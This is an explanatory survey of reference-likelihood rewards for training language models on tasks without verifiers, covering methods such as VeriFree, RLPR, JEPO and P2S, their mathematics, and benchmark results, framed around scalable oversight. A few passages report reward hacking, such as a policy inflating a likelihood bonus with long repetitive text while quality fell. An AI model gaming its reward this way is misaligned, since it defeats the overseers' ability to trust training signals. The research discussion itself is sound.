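# Can the likelihood of human-written reference answers extend oversight to tasks without verifiers?

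## What verifiers, judges and references are, and what oversight asks of them

A reference-likelihood reward is a signal for training language models on tasks whose answers no program can check. The model in training writes out some reasoning, and the training procedure measures how probable a model finds a human-written answer after reading that reasoning. Reasoning that makes the answer more probable gets a higher reward. This might extend to medicine, science and open-ended writing a style of training that has worked best in mathematics and programming, where programs can check results. It is also relevant to a problem in AI safety, which is how people can keep supervising systems whose work they can no longer easily check. A signal may help to train a model without helping anyone to supervise it, so the terms used for training and for supervision need careful definition.

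### Training by reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and produces text by drawing one token after another. The simplest way to train it for a task is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of texts that people supply as examples of good work. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts, so it doesn't need a text to copy. Each attempt is given a number called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-reward ones more likely.

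The model being trained is called the policy, and the version of it before this training is the initial model. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the usual notation, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, for the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the model has parameters $\theta$. In the simplest setting, the state is the question and the action is the whole response. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) divides that response into a reasoning trace, the text the policy writes before its answer, and the answer itself.

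The reward is usually a single number at the end of a trace that may run to many pages, so it does not show which step deserves the credit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, explains why people accept this drawback. For many tasks, nobody can easily demonstrate the right path, but it is possible to check whether the final answer is right.

A verifier is a program or fixed rule that decides whether an answer is correct. For a sum such as 1/4 + 1/4, it extracts the policy's final answer and compares it with the answer key, which gives 1/2. For code, it runs unit tests, which are small checks that the code returns the right output. For a mathematical proof in a formal language, it is a proof checker such as Lean. Training on such verdicts is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies,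 traces the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and its popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

In the procedure that DeepSeek-R1 used, group relative policy optimisation, the policy attempts the same question several times and the attempts compete with one another. Write $\bar r$ for the average reward over the group of attempts and $\sigma$ for their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. An attempt that earns reward $r$ then has the advantage

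$$A = \frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose the policy tries the sum eight times and two attempts reach 1/2. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The procedure then makes the two correct responses, including their traces, more probable and the other six less probable. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

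Suppose a patient asks whether to stop a blood-pressure tablet that causes dizziness, and a specialist has written a three-paragraph reply. No simple rule separates good replies from bad ones, but a judge might. A judge is a language model, or sometimes a person, that reads the policy's reply and scores it by its own assessment, with or without a written list of criteria. Gupta and Joshi count model judges as a family of verifier, as does much of the literature. The distinction is still worth keeping, because nobody can reliably predict a model's assessment the way anyone can work out a rule's verdict by reading the rule in advance.

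The specialist's reply is a reference, an answer or text that comes with the task and serves as the target. The key to the sum is also a reference, though a very short one. Conventional verification needs both a trusted key or test and a way to check answers against it, and Gupta and Joshi describe a growing set of rewards that drop one or the other. A judge with a list of criteria can work without the reference. A reference-likelihood reward keeps the reference but drops the check. It scores the trace by the probability of the specialist's words, so nothing has to judge whether the policy's own reply is good.

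Open research questions have no reference answers. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, selected from roughly three million. Each question had to be at least two years old and to have drawn interest from readers. The topics include mathematics and bioacoustics, the study of animal sounds, and some questions ask for the title of a half-remembered novel.

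### Three ways to lack a verifier

A task can lack a verifier for three quite different reasons, and a reference is available in only two of the cases.

The mildest case is a short answer that can be written in more forms than the rules can match. If a policy correctly answers the sum with "0.5", a program that compares strings of characters may still mark it wrong. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured how often this happens by rewriting 4,990 correct answers in ways that preserve their mathematical meaning and running four widely used checkers on the results. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Most of the rejections were over trivial differences. For one checker, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures, and adding a full stop to an accepted expression could cause it to be rejected. The checkers also accepted wrong answers, though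 less often. One accepted 10,001 where the key gave 10,000, because it tolerated any difference of up to one part in ten thousand.

Better programming can repair much of that in mathematics, but it helps less as answers become wordier. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers recognise on average 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. *TinyV* (2025), a study of wrongly rejected answers, finds that the main cause is natural language in either the policy's response or the answer key, so even a biology question with a four-word answer may have no dependable verifier.

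The patient's question poses a deeper problem than matching, because two sound replies may share hardly a sentence. One might explain the dizziness and advise against stopping suddenly, while another asks about the dose and sends the patient back to the clinic. Yang and colleagues attribute the difficulty of such tasks to standards that depend on context, which can make several responses valid. They distinguish tasks with an easy mechanical check, tasks with no fixed target, and a middle group they call semi-verifiable, where partial checks or scoring against a reference are still possible. The patient's question belongs in the middle group because one good answer has been written down, though an unknown number of other answers would also be good.

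Some tasks have no known correct answer. Nie and colleagues run automated checks on proposed solutions to such tasks, and they call these checks validators rather than verifiers because they can rule out some false answers but cannot establish that an answer is true. Human experts make the final decision.

An unsolved problem may still have a verifier. If mathematicians can state an open conjecture in Lean, the proof checker can verify a correct proof whoever or whatever produces it. But as Gupta and Joshi point out, Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement captures the problem people had in mind. The hard cases are questions like the one in bioacoustics, where no answer is known and no program could check one. A reference-likelihood reward cannot be computed for these questions because there is no reference answer.

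### Oversight, and what makes it scalable

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a 2025 research seminar, treats human oversight as a control and safety layer that people deliberately build within a larger system of risk management to prevent bad outcomes from AI systems. Training is one place where people can exercise oversight, because whoever decides which attempts earn a reward influences what the model becomes.

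Scalable oversight is accurate supervision of systems that may be more capable than their supervisor. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) describe the problem as how to provide accurate training supervision for increasingly powerful models. In their example, a model must determine from hundreds of pages of records which laws a company has broken, and it outputs a yes or no for each law. To check the output directly, a human expert would have to read all the records, which is an unreasonable amount of work for a single training label.

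*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents two older definitions of the oversight problem. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described it as making effective use of limited human oversight, which makes it a shortage of time. Bowman and colleagues (2022) described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, which makes it a shortage of competence. The company records are mostly a problem of time, since a patient expert could in principle read them all.

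Sometimes no expert is competent enough to judge an answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers tasks that span several specialisms, so that no single person can confirm an answer. A cardiologist may be able to say that a set of symptoms does not point to heart disease without being able to name the illness. That is much weaker evidence than a correct diagnosis, and a model trained on it still has most of the task left to learn. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the wider problem as a dependency trap, in which people want AI systems most where expert judgment is scarce or unreliable, but need that same judgment to have confidence in the systems.

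One response is to have other models do some of the supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 researchers and officials contributed, notes that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and warns that human operators may then struggle to verify that oversight. This difficulty is a reason, besides convenience, to study a signal that is based on human writing and needs no judge.

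A reference eases the shortage of specialists' time on the task it was written for, because the specialist writes one reply and the training procedure can score any number of traces against it. But each new question needs a new reply, and the training signal reflects the specialist's competence as well as their wording.

### Four tests for a signal

Yang and colleagues end their review of reward methods with the observation that the cost of a reward, its independence and its validity are distinct properties, which researchers must evaluate separately. A cheap signal may be invalid, and a signal that owes nothing to the policy may still be wrong. Independence and validity carry over directly to the question of oversight. Cost matters less there than a prior question, whether the signal exists for the task at all. The definition of scalable oversight also brings in a requirement that is not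 on their list, here called reach, because a supervisor who may be less capable than the system needs a signal that survives the difference. A signal that extends oversight must therefore have four properties:

- Coverage: it is possible to compute the signal for the task.
- Validity: better work gets a higher score.
- Independence: the evidence behind the score does not come from the model that receives it.
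- Reach: the signal stays informative when the model is better than its supervisors.

A valid signal may not cover every task. Lean's verdict on a formal proof is among the most trustworthy signals in the field, but no such verdict exists for the patient's question. Even within arithmetic, Xin distinguishes validity from coverage by counting a checker's crashes separately from its rejections. One of the four checkers returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewritten answers but made no mistakes on the rest. A single error rate would have hidden this difference.

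A model can assign a probability to any text, but this coverage does not make the probability a valid measure of quality. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) shows this in an experiment that gave a policy a bonus based on the probability of its own response, provided the response also satisfied a verifier. The average log-likelihood of responses rose from −1.50 to −0.68, while a separate score for response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The policy had drifted into long, repetitive text, which is highly predictable, and the average response grew from 485 tokens to 1,677. The bonus used the likelihood of the policy's own writing, not of a human reference, so the result does not carry over directly to reference-likelihood rewards.

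Suppose next that the answer key to the sum has a misprint and gives 1/4. The evidence is wholly independent of the policy, but the reward goes to the wrong answer. Such errors are not rare, even in material that researchers rely on. Gupta and Joshi cite wrong reference solutions for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark.

Conversely, a score can be valid without being independent, as when the policy's own majority answer replaces the key. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were. Wrong answers seldom agree with one another, so a wrong attempt usually differed from the wrong majority answer and correctly earned nothing. These rewards were mostly correct even though they depended only on the policy's own answers. In a longer run with the same kind of reward, the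 share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within some 260 training steps, while the reward kept rising. A score may therefore be valid at the start of training because of how the policy answers at that point, which training then changes.

Independence is less clear-cut for a reference-likelihood reward than for a key or a vote, because a person writes the reference but a model computes its probability. In several of the methods, that model is the policy itself.

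A signal can lose reach while looking much the same. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had language models judge solutions to mathematical problems without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but 17% of those from a stronger model, Qwen3-32B. The judge gave verdicts in both cases and was a separate model from those it scored. But the mistakes were different, since the weak model tended to contradict itself, while the stronger one carried an early slip through an otherwise coherent argument. The comparable worry with a reference is that the specialist's answer stays the same while the policy improves.

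Yang and colleagues observe that a reference brings in evidence from outside the model and can keep the model from merely confirming itself. They also observe that a reference may contain a good deal of expert supervision and represent only some of the acceptable answers. These observations lead to two rival claims about reference-likelihood rewards. One is that the signal reduces dependence on judges, because it is based on what a person wrote and not on a model's evaluation of the answer. The other is that the signal inherits the limits of whoever wrote the references, and that the references may be scarce, wrong or below the level of the model being trained.

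## How a reference answer is turned into a reward

A reference-likelihood reward replaces the verifier's verdict in an otherwise ordinary training step. The published methods differ mainly in how they combine the probabilities of the reference's tokens into a single number. This determines whether a method can use references several paragraphs long or is limited to references of a few words.

### One training step

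*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version called VeriFree. In each training step, the policy receives 16 questions and writes eight responses to each. The procedure replaces the policy's own answer in each response with the reference answer, then feeds the question, the reasoning trace and the reference answer back into the policy as one text.

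Because the whole text already exists, a single forward pass, which is one run of the text through the network, gives the probability of every token in the reference. This takes much less compute than writing an answer token by token. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* that the policy need not write an answer at all, since the reward does not depend on it.

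The trace and the reference answer must be joined carefully, because the bracket that closes the tag before the answer can merge with the next character into a single token. The procedure would then score a different sequence of tokens from the one the policy produced. VeriFree therefore ends the trace just before that bracket. When Zhou and colleagues split the text at the visible tag instead, training became unstable.

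Write $x$ for the question, $z$ for the trace and $y^\star$ for the reference, which has $T$ tokens. The forward pass gives each token's probability after the question, the trace and the earlier tokens of the reference:

$$c_t = \pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x, z, y^\star_{<t}).$$

The probability of the whole reference is the product of these numbers:

$$\pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, z) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} c_t.$$

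Suppose a reference answer has three tokens and the policy has written two traces, A and B. The table gives the token probabilities with no trace and after each trace, along with three ways of combining the probabilities. Logarithms here and below are natural.

| | Token probabilities | Product | Mean | Log of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.37 | −3.22 |
| Trace A | 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.73 | −1.02 |
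| Trace B | 0.5, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.57 | −1.83 |

VeriFree uses the product as each trace's reward, then subtracts the average reward of the other traces in the group. This is close to DeepSeek-R1's group-relative advantage, but without dividing by the standard deviation. If A and B are the whole group, A's advantage is +0.20 and B's is −0.20. The update makes A more probable and B less probable, even though B made the reference four times as likely as it was with no reasoning.

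VeriFree and the other methods below use probabilities from the policy itself. Yang and colleagues warn that, in self-judging in general, a policy and its evaluator may adapt to the same errors.

### The probability reward and exact matching

The probability reward is the product itself, $R_{\text{prob}} = \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, z)$. On average it is the same as the reward from a very strict verifier, one that gives 1 to an answer identical to the reference and 0 to everything else. To see why, fix the trace and let the policy draw an answer $y$. The strict verifier's expected reward is

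$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y = y^\star\}\big] = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}\{y = y^\star\} = \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, z).$$

Every term of the sum is zero except the one for the reference. After trace A, for example, the policy would write exactly the reference 36% of the time, so the verifier's rewards would be ones and zeros that average 0.36, while the probability reward is 0.36 every time.

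The two rewards therefore have the same expected value, but the probability reward is less noisy. Suppose the policy writes trace A half the time and trace B the other half. The strict verifier's reward then has a variance of about 0.192, of which 0.182 comes from randomness in the answer the policy draws after a trace and only 0.010 from the difference between the traces. The probability reward removes the first part and keeps the second, which helps to tell a good trace from a bad one.

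Zhou and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the gradient, which is the direction in which training moves the model's parameters. Let $\hat G_{\text{ver}}$ be the estimate of the gradient from one attempt under the strict verifier and $\hat G_{\text{prob}}$ the estimate under the probability reward. The estimate $\hat G_{\text{prob}}$ is the average of $\hat G_{\text{ver}}$ over all the answers that could follow the trace, so the law of total variance gives

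$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat G_{\text{ver}}) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y \mid z}(\hat G_{\text{ver}})\big] + \operatorname{Var}_z(\hat G_{\text{prob}}).$$

An average of variances cannot be negative, so the probability reward never has the noisier gradient. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar theorem that also covers subtracting the other traces' average.

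This equivalence holds only when exactly one string counts as correct. A good mathematical verifier accepts both 8/5 and 1.6, whereas the probability reward counts only the form that the reference uses. In principle the reward could add up the probabilities of all acceptable answers, but Tang and colleagues note that someone would first have to list them, which takes a lot of work when it is possible at all.

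The condition roughly holds for short factual answers, but it fails badly for the patient's question about the blood-pressure tablet. The equivalent verifier there would be a poor one, because it would reject every reply that differed by even a word from the specialist's three paragraphs.

### Averaging over the tokens

The product of the token probabilities is also very sensitive to individual words. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) compare the token probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. Only the first probability differs, by 0.04, but the second product is five times the first. If the first token had a low probability only because the policy would have started with a synonym, the fivefold difference reflects word choice and not the quality of the reasoning. The mean rises only from 0.537 to 0.550.

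RLPR therefore uses the mean, and it subtracts the mean $r_0$ that the same reference gets when it follows the question directly, with no trace:

$$\hat r = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t - r_0,\; 0,\; 1\right).$$

The clip function replaces any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1. The subtraction is there because the wording of the question and the reference can raise or lower the score regardless of what the trace contains. In the worked example, the reward is 0.37 for trace A and 0.20 for trace B.

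All traces for a question share the same no-trace baseline, so subtracting it doesn't change the differences between their rewards. The baseline affects training only through clipping, since traces that do worse than no reasoning all get a reward of zero, however harmful they are. RLPR also drops questions on which the rewards hardly vary, using a threshold that follows the average spread of recent rewards. Those questions are usually too easy or too hard for the policy to learn from.

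In *Native Reasoning Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that the mean also has a weakness, because easy tokens can dominate it. For example, a third trace, C, might give the three tokens probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.95. Its mean is 0.65, higher than trace B's 0.57, even though C makes the difficult middle token less likely than it was with no trace. C's product is only 0.045, against B's 0.16. If the middle token is the name of the drug and the others are grammar, the mean gives the wrong trace the higher reward. Wang and colleagues link this weakness to policy collapse, in which the policy settles on trivial or empty traces.

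Two kinds of remedy have been proposed. One is the geometric mean, the $T$-th root of the product of the token probabilities, which a single improbable token can pull down sharply. The other gives more weight to tokens that had low probability under the policy without a trace. Dividing each token's probability by its no-trace probability and summing the results gives trace A a score of 6.35, B 6.00 and C about 4.53, which puts B ahead of C again.

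These remedies bring back some of the sensitivity that Yu and colleagues wanted to remove. A low-probability token may carry the substance of the answer or may be an arbitrary choice between synonyms, and its probability doesn't distinguish the two. Choosing between a mean and a weighted sum is therefore partly a guess about which kind of token is more common in the references.

### Long references and the logarithm

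Length causes a more serious problem for the probability reward. If a reference has 200 tokens, roughly the length of the specialist's reply, and a trace raises the probability of every token from 0.40 to 0.45, the probability of the whole reference rises from about $3 \times 10^{-80}$ to about $4 \times 10^{-70}$. Both are effectively zero. The differences in reward between traces are just as small, so the update does almost nothing. VeriFree's training data avoided this problem because Zhou and colleagues kept only references of fewer than seven tokens.

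Dividing by the group's standard deviation would restore the scale of the rewards but not much of the information in them. The better probability above is about 17 billion times the worse one. If the best of eight traces is that far ahead of the rest, its advantage is +2.65 and the advantage of each of the other seven is −0.38, however much they differ from one another.

The log-probability reward replaces the product with a sum:

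$$R_{\text{log}} = \log \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, z) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log c_t.$$

Each token now adds its own term to the reward. For the 200-token reference, the likelihood gain is $200 \times \log(0.45/0.40)$, or about 23.6, which is easily large enough to train on. In the three-token example, the gains over no trace are 2.20 for A and 1.39 for B. Both rewards rank the traces in the same order, since a logarithm preserves order, but they scale the differences differently. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand increases the log-probability reward as much as a rise from one in a thousand to certainty, but it barely changes the probability reward.

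*GeneralThinker* (2026) uses this reward in its plain form. It puts the reference into the box where the policy wrote its final answer and computes the reference's log-probability under the current policy. Kwiatkowski and colleagues favour the log-probability partly because language models already learn to raise it during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

The reward is a sum over tokens, so longer references tend to produce larger rewards and count for more in training unless the sum is divided by $T$.

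The log-probability reward has a further subtlety, which concerns the order of averaging and taking logarithms. The probability that the policy eventually produces the reference, whichever trace it writes, is the average of $\pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, z)$ over traces. The natural objective is the logarithm of that average. The log-probability reward maximises the average of the logarithms instead, and by Jensen's inequality this can never be larger:

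$$\log \mathbb{E}_z\big[\pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, z)\big].$$

JEPO, the method that Tang and colleagues propose, narrows the gap by averaging over a group of $n$ traces before it takes the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(n)} = \mathbb{E}_{z_1,\dots,z_n}\left[\log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, z_i)\right].$$

With one trace, this is the ordinary log-probability objective. As $n$ grows, it approaches the logarithm of the true average probability. For traces A and B, the average probability is 0.26, which has a logarithm of −1.35, while the average of the logarithms is −1.43.

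The expression inside the brackets is a single number for the whole group, so JEPO needs a way to share the credit. It recalculates the number without each trace in turn and takes the difference. Writing $p_i$ for the probability of the reference after trace $i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j \;-\; \log \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} p_j.$$

Trace A gets +0.49 and trace B gets −0.33. JEPO then divides the advantages by their standard deviation and limits them to between −1 and 1, because raw log-probabilities vary far more than a verifier's ones and zeros. It also applies a penalty of 10 to responses in the wrong format and a small penalty for drifting from the initial model. Tang and colleagues ran their main experiments with four traces per question.

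The JEPO paper advises against dividing the log-probability by the length of the reference, and reports that JEPO does not work well on mathematical proofs with that division. Without it, however, the best trace dominates the group's sum whenever references are long. If that trace makes the reference billions of times more likely than the others do, as in the 200-token example, removing any other trace barely changes the sum. In a group of four, each of the other traces then gets about $\log(3/4)$, or −0.29. So JEPO mostly separates the best trace from the rest, while the plain log-probability reward still distinguishes among all of them.

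### The two parts of the update

A reference-likelihood reward depends on the policy's parameters, because the policy computes the reference's probability, whereas an ordinary verifier assigns each answer a fixed reward. Training can therefore raise the reward either by making the policy write traces that lead to the reference or by making the reference more probable after whatever trace the policy has written.

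Both appear when the objective is differentiated. For the probability reward, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{prob}} = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, z)\Big],$$

and for the log-probability reward it is

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{log}} = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, z)\Big].$$

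The trace term, the part with $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)$, is ordinary reinforcement learning. It makes a trace more or less probable according to its reward. In practice, the group comparison replaces the raw reward in this term, so trace A's multiplier is +0.20 under the probability reward and +0.81 under the log-probability reward.

The part with $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, z)$, which can be called the reference term, is supervised fine-tuning on the human-written answer with the policy's trace placed in front of it. Tang and colleagues observe that without a trace, the log-probability method reduces to supervised fine-tuning.

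The two rewards give the reference term different weights. Under the log-probability reward the weight is always 1, so the policy learns to produce the reference even after a bad trace. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a trace ends with a total of 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. The reference term still trains the policy to write 6, and they suspect that this teaches it to let its answers contradict its reasoning. The probability reward gives such a trace little weight, because 6 is improbable after it. But on a 200-token reference the same weight is around $10^{-70}$, so the policy doesn't learn the reference at all.

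Wang and colleagues derive a general rule for these weights. If the reward is a smooth function $f$ of the token probabilities, the weight on token $t$ in the reference term is $c_t\,\partial f/\partial c_t$. For the mean this equals $c_t/T$, so tokens get more weight the better the policy already predicts them.

Other methods set the balance by hand or leave out the reference term. Tang and colleagues multiply it by a coefficient between 0 and 0.01 for short mathematical answers, but by about 1 for longer references such as proofs. RLPR has no reference term. It treats the reward as a fixed number and uses it to reinforce everything the policy wrote, including its own answer.

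The split matters for interpreting results because a policy may get better at predicting references either by reasoning better or by learning from the references directly, as in supervised fine-tuning. Both raise the reward, so the final reward isn't enough to tell them apart. It helps to compare the method with plain supervised fine-tuning on the same data and to check whether the policy still writes traces. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments with long references, the traces shrank to almost nothing.

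### Scoring a single step

A reward for the whole trace does not show which step deserves the credit, but a likelihood gain can be computed just as easily for part of a trace. Suppose trace A has two steps, and the probability of the reference rises from 0.04 to 0.12 after the first and to 0.36 after the second. Each step triples the probability, so each has a gain of 1.10, and the two gains add up to the 2.20 for the whole trace. A second step that left the probability at 0.12 would have had a gain of zero.

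*P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with probabilistic process supervision, which compares each step with a worked solution that leads to the reference. To produce that solution, the policy first sees the question and the reference and writes several candidates. The method then discards those in the wrong format and keeps the one after which the reference has the highest log-probability.

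P2S then cuts an ordinary trace, written without sight of the reference, into steps of equal length. After each step it asks how much the trace so far helps to predict the rest of the worked solution. Write $z_{\le i}$ for the trace up to step $i$, $\tilde z_{\le i}$ for a masked version of the same text, and $s_k$ for the part of the worked solution from position $k$ onwards. The reward for an intermediate step is

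$$r_i = \max_k \big[\log \pi_\theta(s_k \mid x, z_{\le i}) - \log \pi_\theta(s_k \mid x, \tilde z_{\le i})\big].$$

P2S subtracts the baseline because some continuations are probable whatever comes before them. Because it takes the maximum, the trace does not have to progress at the same rate as the worked solution and gets credit for the remainder it predicts best. The search takes a fair amount of compute, since the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of steps, so P2S caps how many steps a trace can have. The reward for the last step is just the log-probability of the reference after the whole trace, with no baseline subtracted.

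P2S combines the step rewards in a weighted average that gives later steps more weight, so the policy can explore early in a trace without losing much reward. It uses this average only when every trace in the group has failed, because a verifier would then give them all zero, which would not help the policy learn. If any trace reaches a correct answer, P2S gives all the well-formed traces an ordinary outcome reward instead. A response in the wrong format gets −1. P2S therefore still needs a way to recognise a correct answer.

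Zhong and colleagues illustrate the fallback with two traces that both end in a wrong answer, so an outcome reward would be the same for both. One trace starts by examining the wrong dates and gets 0.12 for that step and 0.09 for a later one. The other identifies the right items at the start and gets 0.87.

This finer signal is further from the human-written reference than the others. A person supplied the final answer, but the policy wrote the worked solution, and P2S selected it from the candidates using the policy's own probabilities. A candidate can reach the right answer through a bad argument, especially when the policy has already seen that answer. If P2S selects such a candidate, it rewards later traces for moving towards the same bad argument.

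## Results on tasks that have no verifier

Most of the evidence for reference-likelihood rewards comes from tasks that have a verifier. Researchers train without the verifier and use it only for testing, since that is the easiest way to tell whether a model has improved. A few studies train and test on long answers that no program can check, and their results are weaker and harder to interpret.

### Short answers in general subjects

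Zhou and colleagues used VeriFree to train three sizes of Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with very short reference answers. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward from a judge, a smaller model that specialises in deciding whether an answer means the same as the reference. The main test was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from law to physics. They chose multiple-choice tests because these are easy to mark.

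Yu and colleagues trained models with RLPR on 77,000 non-mathematical questions from the same source. They compared RLPR with a rule-based verifier on three model families and averaged the scores over four tests of general reasoning, including MMLU-Pro. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Initial model | Method | Before training | With a judge or verifier | With a reference-likelihood reward |
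|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | VeriFree | 33.3 | 47.0 (judge) | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | VeriFree | 47.2 | 63.0 (judge) | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | VeriFree | 59.8 | 65.9 (judge) | 67.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | RLPR | 24.3 | 32.4 (verifier) | 33.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | RLPR | 40.5 | 44.4 (verifier) | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLPR | 44.9 | 54.7 (verifier) | 56.1 |

The reference-likelihood rewards did about as well as the judge and somewhat better than the rules. The largest VeriFree model's lead over the judge came mainly from computer science (7.6 points) and mathematics (3.5 points). The model that learned from the judge was slightly ahead in engineering, health and psychology, which include some of the subjects where people most want an alternative to verifiers.

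The large gains over the initial models may not come entirely from the references, because a model can improve a good deal without any. Yu and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned only from its own majority answers to 500 mathematics questions. Its average on the four general tests rose from 44.9 to 50.5, half of RLPR's improvement. These methods probably work in part by getting a model to use knowledge it already has, and a weak signal may be enough for that.

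VeriFree and RLPR differ more from each other than from their verifier-based alternatives. When Yu and colleagues ran VeriFree's code on Qwen2.5-7B, the model scored 47.6 on TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems, compared with 55.4 for RLPR. Replacing the mean of the token probabilities in RLPR with their product lowered its score to 33.5, but Kwiatkowski and colleagues found almost no difference between the mean and the product on competition mathematics. The length of the reference answers probably explains the different findings, since most answers in competition mathematics are a number or a short expression, while RLPR's training data had no seven-token limit on reference answers.

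In their experiments on short answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tested supervised fine-tuning, which the table above does not include. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, a set of about 7,000 competition problems. Its accuracy rose from 17.1% to 42.7% with an exact-match verifier, 44.2% with the probability reward and 43.3% with the log-probability reward. After supervised fine-tuning on the answers alone, accuracy was 14.4%. So for short mathematical answers, nearly all of the improvement comes from the reasoning trace.

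Those figures are for answers built from the most probable token at each step. When the policy instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, accuracy stays at about 41% with the verifier or the probability reward but falls to 34.7% with the log-probability reward. The log-probability reward heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so the policy learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer, and sampling sometimes picks a wrong one.

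*GeneralThinker* (2026) is a more recent comparison on 11 tests, using Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and 21,204 training questions. In the main experiment, a binary reward for correct answers and a plain log-probability reward had nearly equal averages on mathematics and science, at 31.48% and 31.49%. On general knowledge, the log-probability reward scored 36.4% against 34.6% for the binary reward, and it scored higher on all four tests.

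The full method also adjusts the credit for each token of the trace, giving more to tokens that become more probable when the policy can see the reference answer in the question. This raised the averages to 34.0% in mathematics and science and 37.0% in general knowledge. But more than half of the gain in mathematics and science came from AMC23, a test of 40 problems, where the score rose from 20% to 30%, or four more correct answers. Without limits on the adjustment's size and direction, the general knowledge average fell to 34.3%, below that of the plain log-probability reward.

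These test scores don't directly measure whether the reward picks out good reasoning. Yu and colleagues tested this on a small scale, using 50 general and 50 mathematical questions with eight model responses each. People marked every response as right or wrong, and the researchers calculated how often each reward ranked a correct response above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On the general questions, the rule-based verifier scored 0.61 and a trained judge scored 0.69. RLPR's mean probability beat the judge by about 20%, and it was still ahead when a model with only half a billion parameters supplied the probabilities.

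This is the best direct evidence for the validity of a reference-likelihood reward, since the human marks don't depend on any model's probabilities. But both this evidence and the benchmarks are limited to questions with a definite answer that a person can mark as right or wrong. The benchmarks show that the probability of a short reference can replace a judge that compares an answer with the key. None of these experiments tests questions that have no such key, such as a patient's question about a blood-pressure tablet.

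### Mathematics that a program can partly check

A harder case is mathematics with answers too complicated for a checker to compare reliably. Tang and colleagues first compared JEPO with verifier-based training on MATH, where the two reached similar test accuracy with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With 70 billion parameters, JEPO reached about 70%, modestly higher than verifier-based training.

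They then trained the 70-billion-parameter model on some 22,000 problems from Numina, a larger and harder collection. One of the reference answers there is

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{R},\; x^2 + (a-1)x + 1 \ge 0.$$

A correct answer could state this condition in many ways. Tang and colleagues estimate that their checker, which uses the algebra program SymPy, cannot handle at least 40% of the problems. Training with the checker therefore gets a usable signal from only part of the data, whereas JEPO can use all of it.

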